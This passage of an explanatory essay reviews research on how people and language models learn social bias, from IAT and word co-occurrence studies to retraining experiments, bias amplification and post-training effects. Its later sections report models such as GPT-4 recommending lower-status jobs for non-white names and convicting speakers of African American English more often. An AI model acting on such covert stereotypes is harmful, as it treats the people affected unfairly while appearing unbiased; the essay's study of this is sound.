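| Plainly bad, such as "hate" | 615 | 569 |
| Neutral, but usually with good things | 576 | 628 |
| Neutral, but usually with bad things | 613 | 582 |

The neutral verbs had almost as strong an effect as the plainly good and bad ones. Other verbs with the same ratings that don't usually appear with good or bad words had no such effect. An earlier version with 78 students, which used words instead of pictures, showed a weaker form of the same pattern (effect sizes of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 with pictures).

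Conscious opinion can't easily explain this, since hardly anyone has a view on whether providing is good. But Hauser and Schwarz did not control which words their participants had encountered over the years, and they tested only four verbs of each kind. Testing more participants makes the averages for those verbs more precise, but it doesn't show that other verbs would behave the same way.

Researchers can control people's exposure to a word by inventing it. Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020), in *How emotion is learned*, ran five experiments in which English speakers read nine invented words in passages that were consistently positive, neutral or negative. In a similar later study, Lana (2021) found that after five readings, new words for concrete things (like "boat") had taken on the tone of their passages, but new words for abstract ideas (like "religion") had not. Dong, Mak and colleagues,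 in *Learning new words via reading*, describe such results as mixed.

So a new word can, at least sometimes, acquire a good or bad tone after a few encounters. This matters for social bias because the name of an unfamiliar group is also a new word. A person who has met the name of a minority only in crime reports could come to dislike the name before learning anything about the people. However, Lana asked participants to rate the words, so the learned tone was explicit, whereas the tone of "cause" appears only in the indirect task. Five encounters with a new word may have a different kind of effect from a lifetime of encounters with an old one.

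### Newspapers, television and pictures

Outside the laboratory, the effects look smaller. Lynott and colleagues preregistered their prediction that Daily Mail readers would show more bias than Guardian readers on the immigration IAT built from the two newspapers' wording. Among the 160 participants left after exclusions, Mail readers averaged a D score of 0.91 and Guardian readers 0.79, an effect size of 0.31. The main test gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but in the abstract they report only that Mail readers showed a larger bias.

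Among people who read their paper at least once a week, the effect size rose to 0.43 and was statistically significant (p = 0.013). The researchers had said in advance that the effect might be larger in people who relied more on one paper, so this result is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed only afterwards. They calculate that a follow-up would need at least 352 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3.

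The study's other results suggest that newspaper wording could explain only a small part of the bias. By a common convention, a D score above 0.65 is strong, and Guardian readers scored well above that, though the test may have pushed up everyone's score by using "alien" and "outsider" as words for immigrants and "illegal" as one of the negative words. The gap between the two groups was only 0.12. They differed much more when asked whether immigration was too high, with answers 1.04 standard deviations apart, over three times the difference on the IAT. We would expect this if people pick a paper that agrees with them, or if its open arguments persuade them, but not if the main influence were a pattern of words that readers never notice.

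Experiments with news and political speech have had inconsistent results. In a 2012 experiment by Arendt that Lynott and colleagues describe, emotional news stories about criminal foreigners briefly strengthened the association between foreigners and crime, while unemotional stories had no effect. In *Psychological effects of anti-Arab politics on American and Arab peoples’ views*, more than 750 participants in the United States and the United Arab Emirates encountered pro-Arab rhetoric, anti-Arab rhetoric or neither. The rhetoric made no detectable difference to their IAT scores (p = 0.191). Americans and Arabs both preferred their own group in every condition, though the preference was weaker among Arabs.

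A null result like this is weak evidence about the effect of a lifetime of exposure, because adults have already heard a great deal about Arabs or Americans and one more speech adds little. It is also hard to extrapolate from the positive results, because an association that grows after one news story may disappear by the next day.

Surveys of television viewers cover longer periods than experiments but lack their controls. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined five decades of research on whether heavy viewers come to see the world as television portrays it. The average correlation between viewing and such beliefs was about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. That average covers many beliefs besides social bias, such as how dangerous the world is. A small average is not surprising in a country where almost everyone watches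 television, because light viewers also live among heavy viewers and talk to them.

Television can also pass on bias without words. In *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior* (2009), Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady studied 11 popular American programmes and found that characters showed less friendly expressions and body language towards Black characters than towards white characters of similar status. A transcript would not have recorded this difference. The researchers then showed some viewers clips in which the body language favoured white characters, and other viewers clips in which it favoured Black characters. The first group showed more pro-white bias afterwards, even though viewers couldn't identify the pattern when asked.

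Pictures seem to carry more gender bias than text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) compared over a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb with text from the same platforms. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", the images linked the categories more strongly with one sex than the text did. In a preregistered experiment, they asked some people to search Google for images of occupations and others to search for written descriptions. Afterwards, the people who had searched for images associated the occupations more strongly with men or women than the others did.

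A photograph of a banker usually shows the banker's sex, which a written description can leave out. For people who can see, text is only one source of gender bias and perhaps one of the milder ones. This weakens the first of the five matches between people and machines (that both get an association from the same kind of material) when the machine has learned only from text.

### Pairings that a learner could count

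Some of these experiments suggest that people learn from pairings. How much they could learn depends on which pairings they can track. Apsel and Jones distinguish two kinds of co-occurrence in their study of the ten original WEAT comparisons. In direct co-occurrence, two words appear near each other, as "boat" and "dock" do. In second-order co-occurrence, two words share neighbours, as "boat" and "ship" do, even if they rarely appear together.

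Apsel and Jones measure direct co-occurrence by comparing how often two words appear within five words of each other with how often they would by chance. Suppose "daughter" appears in 1% of stretches of text and "kitchen" in 2%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02%. If they appear together in 0.08%, that is four times the chance rate, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. Pairs that appear together less often than chance would have negative scores, but these are mostly noise, so Apsel and Jones set them to zero.

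The second-order score builds on the first. Take the ten words most strongly paired with "boat", and look up how strongly each is paired with "ship". If three of them have scores of 3, 2 and 1 with "ship" and the rest have none, the total is 6, or 0.6 per word. Then do the same starting from the neighbours of "ship", and add the two results. (The real procedure uses longer lists for more common words and can give extra weight to the strongest pairings.)

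These are the effect sizes for five of the associations:

| Expected association | Direct | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Maths male, arts female | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 0.34 | 1.71 |

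The values 0.45, 0.25 and 0.34 were not statistically significant. So someone who noticed only which words appear together in web text could pick up the stereotypes about maths and science, but not the one about mental illness.

Unger and colleagues (2023), in *No frills*, argue that infants and children, unlike language-processing models, may mainly learn direct co-occurrences, and that the speech they hear is rich in them. Apsel and Jones cite research in which children shift from direct to second-order relations at around preschool age. If both are right, biases that appear in direct pairings should develop earlier in children than those that appear only in second-order ones. The theory that people learn bias from word statistics makes this testable prediction, and other theories give no obvious reason to expect it. Testing it would require word counts from speech to children rather than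 from web text.

The two measures give different results for race, which a single score would hide. In the direct counts, Black and white names both appeared with pleasant words more often than with unpleasant ones, but the gap was wider for white names. In the second-order counts, Black names were closer to unpleasant words in two of the three tests. Apsel and Jones suggest that people praise openly and disparage indirectly, especially when writing about marginalised groups. That is possible, but Black names are also rare in much American text. This rarity distorted the Twitter study by van Loon and colleagues and could also affect these scores.

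### Understanding that a claim is false

People often learn faster from being told something than from repeated pairings. Someone who hears that a restaurant gave forty people food poisoning doesn't need to hear its name next to "sick" forty times. Psychologists call learning from pairings associative and learning from statements propositional, because a proposition is a claim that can be true or false.

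Some evidence fits the idea that pairings produce implicit bias and statements produce explicit bias, though the idea may be too simple. In *Acquisition of conscious and unconscious knowledge of semantic prosody* (2023), Guo, Zheng and colleagues taught people the good or bad tone of words in a second language. Those who were trying to learn gained more conscious knowledge than those who picked it up incidentally, but about the same amount of unconscious knowledge. In a 2008 study by Ranganath and Nosek, people who learned about the bad behaviour of a few individuals immediately extended their implicit dislike to other members of the group, while their stated attitudes took longer to spread.

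But statements also change implicit bias. *Repeated evaluative pairings and evaluative statements* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2017) reports six experiments comparing statements with repeated pairings. Some participants repeatedly saw members of a group paired with pleasant or unpleasant images, while others were only told that such pairings were coming. The statement shifted IAT scores at least as much as the pairings did, so we can't treat an IAT score as a record of how often a person has encountered two things together.

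The two kinds of learning differ most clearly when a claim is denied. Suppose a child has heard several times that Zarpies eat flowers, and an adult then says, "It isn't true that Zarpies eat flowers." A program that counts pairings finds "Zarpies" near "flowers" once more and strengthens the link. Many such programs remove "not" and other very common words before counting.

By contrast, a child who understands the sentence works out which claim the adult means, rejects it and stops expecting the next Zarpie to eat flowers. She can also apply the correction to things she heard last week, and ask who told her so and why. If she trusts the adult, one sentence can outweigh all the earlier ones, whereas the program would need many sentences about Zarpies eating something else.

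*Speaking of Kinds* (Foster-Hanson et al., 2022) tested 497 children aged four to seven on invented groups and animals, and on gender. When someone corrected a generic statement by narrowing it to one individual, children were less inclined to think that the category explained what its members were like.

The verb "ease" would make a good test for adults. It often comes before words like "pain" and "tension", so a count of its neighbouring words makes it look as negative as "cause", but anyone who understands "ease the pain" knows that easing pain is good. Hauser and Schwarz included "ease" among their four negative verbs but reported the results for all four together. If "ease" on its own speeds up responses to bad pictures, participants reacted to the words that usually follow it and ignored the meaning of the phrase, whereas faster responses to good pictures would mean they reacted to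 the meaning.

Understanding a sentence doesn't always protect people from bias, and can even create it. Rhodes and colleagues cite experiments in which generic statements meant to express gender equality, such as "girls are as good as boys at maths", often reinforced stereotypes. A count of word pairings in that sentence would link maths equally with girls and boys, but a listener may notice that the speaker used boys as the standard and conclude that boys are the ones who are naturally good at it.

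## Whether training text causes bias in models

Unlike a child's upbringing, a model's training can be repeated with different text. If only the text changes and the bias changes with it, the text was a cause of the bias. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the strongest models of late 2026 because the companies don't publish the training text, so the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

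### Changing the text and training again

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tried the method on OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training text and copies of the model saved during training. They began with 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, and the model has to identify the person the pronoun refers to. They kept the pairs that a saved copy got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

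Next, they took the stretch of training text just before that copy and found the documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs. They replaced the stereotypical pronouns in these documents with those of the opposite sex, so that "he" became "she" near male-dominated jobs. Then they went back to the previous saved copy of the model and trained it on the edited text.

The bias fell in both sizes of the model they tested, for jobs stereotyped as male and for jobs stereotyped as female. They compared these models with copies retrained on the unedited text. This comparison matters because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. It also matters because they had picked sentences on which the model had just made a biased mistake, and some of those mistakes would probably have disappeared by chance.

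Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that these pairings are the only cause. In a parallel experiment on facts, they removed recent documents that mentioned, for example, both France and Paris. The model's accuracy on the affected questions fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. The model had already read a lot of text before the edited stretch, and it may have learned both the facts and its gender stereotypes from that earlier text.

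In an older study, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) used 20 years of New York Times articles to find which documents a bias comes from. Removing each article in turn and retraining would have taken far too long, so they estimated mathematically how much each removal would change the WEAT score linking men with science and women with the arts. They then removed sets of articles and retrained to check the estimates, which were very accurate. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the total, cut the effect size in word2vec embeddings from 1.35 to 0.11. Of 36 sets of articles chosen at random, only two made a significant difference when removed.

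Most of the articles that increased the bias described the work of male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries. An obituary of an astronomer is not prejudiced in itself. The association accumulated across articles because of who had been allowed to become an astronomer and whose deaths the newspaper's editors thought worth reporting.

Removing just 0.07% of a newspaper's articles could reverse its WEAT score. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their WEAT lists, and a handful of articles can change a rare word's embedding a great deal. The reversal therefore reflects the test's fragility as much as the newspaper's content, and doesn't show that a few articles contain nearly all of the newspaper's bias.

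Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on altered text. In one experiment, they added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed. This made the text 59% longer and clearly reduced bias, while duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only a little. In another, they deleted the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful, which reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences. These controls matter because models that are worse at language tend to score lower on bias tests, so any change that slowed learning could have appeared to reduce bias.

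The training text had about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have encountered. It included Wikipedia as well as speech to children, so it wasn't a realistic sample of what a child hears and reads. Even so, its size weakens one objection to the strong claim, namely that only a learner who reads far more than any person could pick up stereotypes from word statistics.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues examined more than 780 saved copies of various models. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language. The model preferred stereotypical sentences more strongly when their words appeared together more often in the training text.

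They also compared 25 models trained on different selections of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral, but raised racial bias on one test and lowered it on another. Keeping only "high-quality" documents raised bias in one collection of text and lowered it in another. When they replaced one collection with another a quarter at a time, the scores on one test were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9, where 50 is neutral.

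Some of these differences may be chance, since models trained on the same text can end up with noticeably different biases. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a smaller model, trained on the same text but with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting point and the order of its training text. On the same test, the ten versions' scores had a standard deviation of 0.84. On a second test, their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points.

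### How 60% becomes 80%

If 60% of the cooks in a model's training data are women, but 80% of the cooks in its output are, the bias amplification is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) introduced a measure that averages such differences over many activities. If the output were also 60% women, the amplification would be zero, but as *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) points out, the model would still be biased, because it would have copied the bias in its data.

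Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure mixes up different errors. A program might wrongly predict that a woman is cooking, or that a person who is cooking is a woman. The measure averages these errors together, so a developer can't use it to work out which one to fix.

Amplification can come from the objective, meaning what the training rewards. Suppose a program has to guess the sex of cooks in photographs too blurred to show it, and 60% of the cooks are women. If it guesses "woman" at random 60% of the time, it will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right in 60%. A program trained only for accuracy will therefore label all the cooks as women, even if its training data are accurate.

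Pretraining gives language models less reason to do this, because it rewards them for getting the probabilities right. But the people who run a model usually choose a "temperature", which controls how strongly it favours the likelier words. At a temperature of T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it has correctly learned 60% for "she" and 40% for "he", a temperature of 0.5 gives:

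0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

At 0.3, the figure is 79%. So one setting, chosen after training, can produce nearly all of the amplification in the example.

In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found further influences on bias amplification, including the model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*). Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what the model had to identify. For example, if a model can detect that someone is a woman but can't identify what she is holding, her sex is the best information it has for guessing the object.

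Language models can amplify bias in practice too. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared 220 occupations in the training text of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same family, with what the model wrote about them. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The gender split for an occupation was on average 25 percentage points from even in the training text and 35 in the output of the model before post-training, mostly in favour of men. The comparison isn't exact, because they counted words in sentences from the training text but classified whole responses from the model, discarding any that mentioned both sexes.

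### What post-training changes

After post-training, OLMo 7B over-represented women in most occupations, whereas its training text leaned towards men. Both were on average 25 points from an even split, so a model can match its training text on this measure and still be biased in the opposite direction.

Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data. The example answers for instruction tuning still favoured men, by 61% to 39%, so copying them can't explain a lean towards women. The data for preference alignment pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the preferred answers were less skewed towards men (an imbalance of 12.8%, against 20.4% in the rejected answers). Training on these pairs may have pushed the model away from whatever distinguished the rejected answers, until it favoured men even less than the preferred answers did.

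The mathematics of preference alignment shows how this could happen. Suppose raters who compare two equally good stories about an engineer choose the one about a woman 55% of the time. Under direct preference optimization, the method used for OLMo, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a woman by (55/45)^(1/β), where β limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds rise 7.4-fold, and an even split becomes 88% women. Real training stops well short of this solution, but a mild preference that no rater would regard as a bias could still become a strong one in the model. The preferences can also come from another AI model, as they did for OLMo.

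Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3 through each stage of training. They asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's sex. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning as before post-training, 2.77 times as high after preference alignment, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. If half the characters in an occupation were women before post-training, these increases would bring the share to 70%, 73% and 76%.

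Again, the instruction data don't explain the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the first increase, because the model couldn't follow instructions before post-training and had to continue the opening of a story instead.

The order of the occupations changed much less than the overall share of women. Across all the stages, the odds that a character was female were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

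Findings on how post-training affects bias seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Yahia and colleagues report that post-training barely changes bias, but they measured whether models assign higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to their opposites, for instance that Italy is full of lazy people rather than diligent ones. Tests based on stories measure how often women appear. A model can write about far more women and still associate carpentry with women less than any other job on the list.

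Researchers can also separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by swapping the post-training data between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment in which two pretrained models were each trained on the other's instruction data. The models' biases still depended mostly on their pretraining. The experiment covered 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence that social bias also comes mostly from pretraining.

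### Closer to beliefs or to the workforce

Whether a model exaggerates real-world patterns is a separate question from whether it exaggerates those in its training data. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for stories about people in 106 occupations. They compared the characters with American labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed.

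All ten models wrote about fewer men than either the labour statistics or the human ratings would suggest, though their overall share of men was closer to the statistics. GPT-4o's share averaged 19 percentage points below the statistics and 24 below the ratings. But when the occupations were ranked by share of men, all ten models' rankings were closer to the raters' beliefs than to the statistics. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rank correlation was 0.64 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics. If there are no ties, it put about 82% of all pairs of occupations in the same order as the raters did, and 77% in the same order as the statistics.

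The second result may be partly an artefact, because the labour statistics combine some occupations that the raters judged separately, such as writers and authors, which makes the ranking less precise. GPT-2 XL, a model from before this kind of post-training became common, made 82% of its characters men. This is consistent with post-training having produced the lean towards women, though GPT-2 XL also differed from the newer models in size and training text.

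Image generators go wrong in more than one direction. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared three of them with actual American hospital executives. These are the percentages of men:

| | Actual | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73 | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Chief financial officer | 65 | 100 | 84 | 42 |
| Chief medical officer | 86 | 100 | 91 | 53 |
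| Chief nursing officer | 9 | 46 | 7 | 38 |

Midjourney exaggerated the male majority in three of the roles and roughly matched the female majority in nursing. DALL-E showed a larger share of men than the real figures in every role, including nursing, where this went against the stereotype. Imagen was closer to an even split than the real figures in every role, and in finance it showed a female majority where the real majority is male.

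*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports an even stronger lean towards men in older versions of Stable Diffusion. Women make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of the hair stylists in one version's pictures. The stereotypical hair stylist is a woman, so it would be misleading to call this "amplified stereotypes".

### What people don't write down

Even a model that copied its training text perfectly would misrepresent the world in some ways, because people rarely write what everybody knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the examples of grass, which writers seldom call green, and plane crashes, which the news covers far more than motorcycle crashes even though plane crashes are rarer. A model that took these frequencies at face value would wrongly conclude that plane crashes are more common.

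More capable models can correct for some of the reporting bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Models that were very large for the time overcame some of the bias that smaller ones had amplified.

Reporting bias could in theory make male-dominated jobs look female-dominated. If there were 970 male carpenters and 30 female ones, and writers called 1% of the men "male carpenters" and half of the women "female carpenters", there would be about 10 mentions of "male carpenters" and 15 of "female carpenters". Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that 60% of carpenters are women.

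People say "blue banana" but rarely "yellow banana", because they tend to mention what is unusual. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested whether writers on Reddit and Wikipedia likewise mention a worker's gender more often when it is unusual for the job. They found little sign of this. Writers mentioned gender, whether male or female, more often for jobs that mostly women do, with a correlation of 0.49 on Reddit. One explanation is that people think of women, and therefore of women's jobs, as gendered in a way that men and their jobs are not.

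The larger distortion is in whom people write about. *Gender bias in machine learning* compared 43,368 texts with official employment figures. In skilled farming, forestry and fishing, men outnumber women by about 3.5 to 1 in the workforce but by 13.8 to 1 in the texts. Clerical workers are mostly women, but the texts referred to men far more often than their share of those jobs would predict. For managers, the texts did not differ significantly from the employment figures.

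People who learn about the world from media face the same problem. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online media present women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. According to Nature Asia, ChatGPT showed the same pattern when it wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, making the women 1.6 years younger on average. When it assessed the résumés, it rated the older men more highly than the women.

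The beliefs in Chen and colleagues' comparison may show the same influence. The median occupation was 56.5% male on the raters' scale, but the true figure is 47.3%, so people's impressions were too male, as the texts are. This is weak evidence, because the raters were judging how male a job seemed, not estimating percentages, and the texts may be skewed because their writers share the same impressions.

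A distorted source matters less when a person has other evidence. An office worker can see that most of the clerical staff are women, whatever the texts suggest. Someone who has never been on a fishing boat has to rely on books, films and the news, and is in much the same position as a model.

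## The gap between stated views and measured associations

Most Americans say they support integrated schools and equal opportunities at work. But they still treat people differently when deciding whom to help, hire, date or sit next to, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Many people with egalitarian views also show bias on the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

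Psychologists explain this gap in two main ways. Some people hide opinions that others would dislike, which is easier on a questionnaire than on a timed task. Others, like Frank, sincerely reject a stereotype, but it comes to mind too quickly for them to stop it. The gap doesn't appear on every topic. Oldenhof and colleagues found that Dutch participants linked Straattaal with people from migrant families both on an IAT and when asked directly, perhaps because saying who speaks a dialect is less awkward than saying who is lazy.

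Chat models can also label a stereotype wrong and still reproduce it. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 completed "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" with "women" for X and "men" for Y, then labelled such sentences wrong. This resembles the gap between people's stated views and their measured associations, but it could have a different cause.

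### Pairing names with words

Bai and colleagues' paper is the published version of the study that introduced the Julia and Ben task. They first tested GPT-4 on standard bias tests, and it did well. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 answered that it didn't 98% of the time. In a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, it answered yes 89.2% of the time for white people and 90.8% for Black people.

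In this word task, the model writes one of the two names beside each family or career word. To score the answer, researchers add the share of family words that received "Julia" to the share of career words that received "Ben", and subtract 1. If "Julia" goes with 3 of 7 family words and "Ben" with 5 of 7 career words, the score is:

3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14

The score can also fall as low as −1, if every word gets the unstereotypical name. A model that writes "Ben" beside every word scores 0. (The formula that Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 0.16 in this example, but the two versions agree at 1 and −1.)

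In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of the seven humanities and "boy" with five of the seven sciences, a score of 0.43. In an answer about race, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four smaller models based on Llama. They covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and weight. Across 33,600 prompts, they found a significant bias for 19 of the 21, though for sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. Larger models tended to be more biased. In the main replication, GPT-4 had an average bias score of 0.39, compared with 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

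The race tests behind these averages gave very different results. In their supporting information, Bai and colleagues report an average of 0.71 when the two choices were the words "black" and "white". When the choices were names typical of Black and white people, the average was −0.03, and it was also close to zero for Hispanic and Asian names. Some of the names were weak clues to race, such as the family names "Johnson" for Black people and "Miller" for white people. But "black" and "white" are also colours, so the high scores may not be entirely about people.

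### From word pairs to decisions

A model could make stereotyped word associations without making biased decisions, so Bai and colleagues wrote decision tasks to match the word tests. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running workshops on weddings and on management, and suggests who should lead which. In another, it describes a Black and a white preschooler in a drawing competition and assigns one to draw "painful" and the other "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so 0.5 is unbiased.

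The models' decisions were biased too, though less strongly than their word pairings. Among the race tasks, the bias was strongest in hiring. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs, such as secretary, and candidates with white names for higher-status ones, such as executive.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the word task and make a decision in the same prompt to test whether the word score predicts the decision. Each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

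This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 still had its word pairings in context when it made the decision. A model that has just written "Ben" beside "management" may give Ben the management workshop only because that is consistent with the earlier pairing. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that both answers would come from the same "individual", as they would with a human participant. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word tests.

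On some topics, the word task can miss a bias entirely. In the main replication, GPT-4's word scores for Black and Hispanic names were almost zero, yet these were among the names it recommended for lower-status jobs. The word task for names used pleasant and unpleasant words, so it measured an attitude, while the hiring task depended on a stereotype about who does which job.

GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time. When the question was whether a female student should study science, its answer was yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Psychologists have found that people's implicit biases also show more clearly when they choose between two candidates than when they assess each one separately.

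### A dialect instead of a name

The word task mentions the groups or gives names that suggest them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used neither. They showed models tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and tweets in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They measured how likely the models were to describe each speaker as, for example, intelligent or lazy.

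Hofmann and colleagues compared the models with a series of human studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose from a list the five adjectives that best described African Americans. The choices have become more favourable over time. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the answers were most like those people gave in 2012. When the models had only the dialect as a cue, their answers were most like those from 1933, and the resemblance weakened with each later study. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five in 1933 and 1951. But people in those studies also chose some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", and the models did not.

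Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the people were asked directly about African Americans, while the models judged a person based on a tweet. People today might also judge a speaker of African American English more harshly than they judge African Americans as a group. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less educated when he used the dialect. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who judged the same tweets.

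Dialect can also suggest that someone is poor or writing informally, so Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors. They found that a general dislike of non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. When a defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. These models are old, and the newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

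Training on human feedback seems to have widened the gap. The adjectives that GPT-3 openly linked with African Americans had an average favourability of 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. For GPT-3.5, which had this training, the average was 1.05. The adjectives linked with the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which is not a significant difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, likewise found that post-training suppresses explicit bias effectively but is much less effective against implicit bias.

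*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who said they were Black with users who wrote their request in the dialect. The two open-weight models tested, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, were more likely to refuse users who said they were Black and hardly ever refused those who wrote in dialect. Users who wrote in dialect also got answers closer to the reference text, though more negative in tone on sensitive topics. The models were helping the speaker rather than judging him, so the result doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues. In both studies, the models responded differently to a stated identity and an implied one.

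### When the model recognises the group

One explanation for the gap is that a model's training against prejudice takes effect only when the model recognises that a question is about a social group. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested this on Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked it either to agree or disagree with statements linking "black" with such things as revolvers, or to pair "black" and "white" with words itself. These are the percentages of biased answers:

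| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with statements (unbiased: 0) | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Pairing words (unbiased: 50) | 64.1 | 91.4 |

Post-training nearly eliminated the stated bias but made the measured one much stronger. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, however, the post-trained model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned in the opposite direction. When they kept "black" and "white" but told the model that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation, so the model seemed to have been treating "black" as a colour all along.

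Sun and colleagues examined the smaller Llama 3 8B to see whether it treated "black" and "white" as races or colours during the pairing task. They recorded the model's internal activity at either word, then inserted it into a prompt that asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, this shifted the answer towards colour. In the model without post-training, the inserted activity hardly favoured either answer. They then replaced the activity during the pairing task with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which suggests that failing to recognise race caused part of the bias.

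English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with people, such as blackmail and black markets. A model that takes the word as a colour may be following that usage. Sun and colleagues compare the model to people who claim not to see race, but such people usually notice a person's race and avoid mentioning it. Someone taking a race IAT knows that the test is about race. The model and the person therefore have a similar gap between stated views and measured associations, but for different reasons, at least on this test. Misreading the word can't explain the gender results, because "Julia" is clearly a woman's name and many models still pair it with "wedding".

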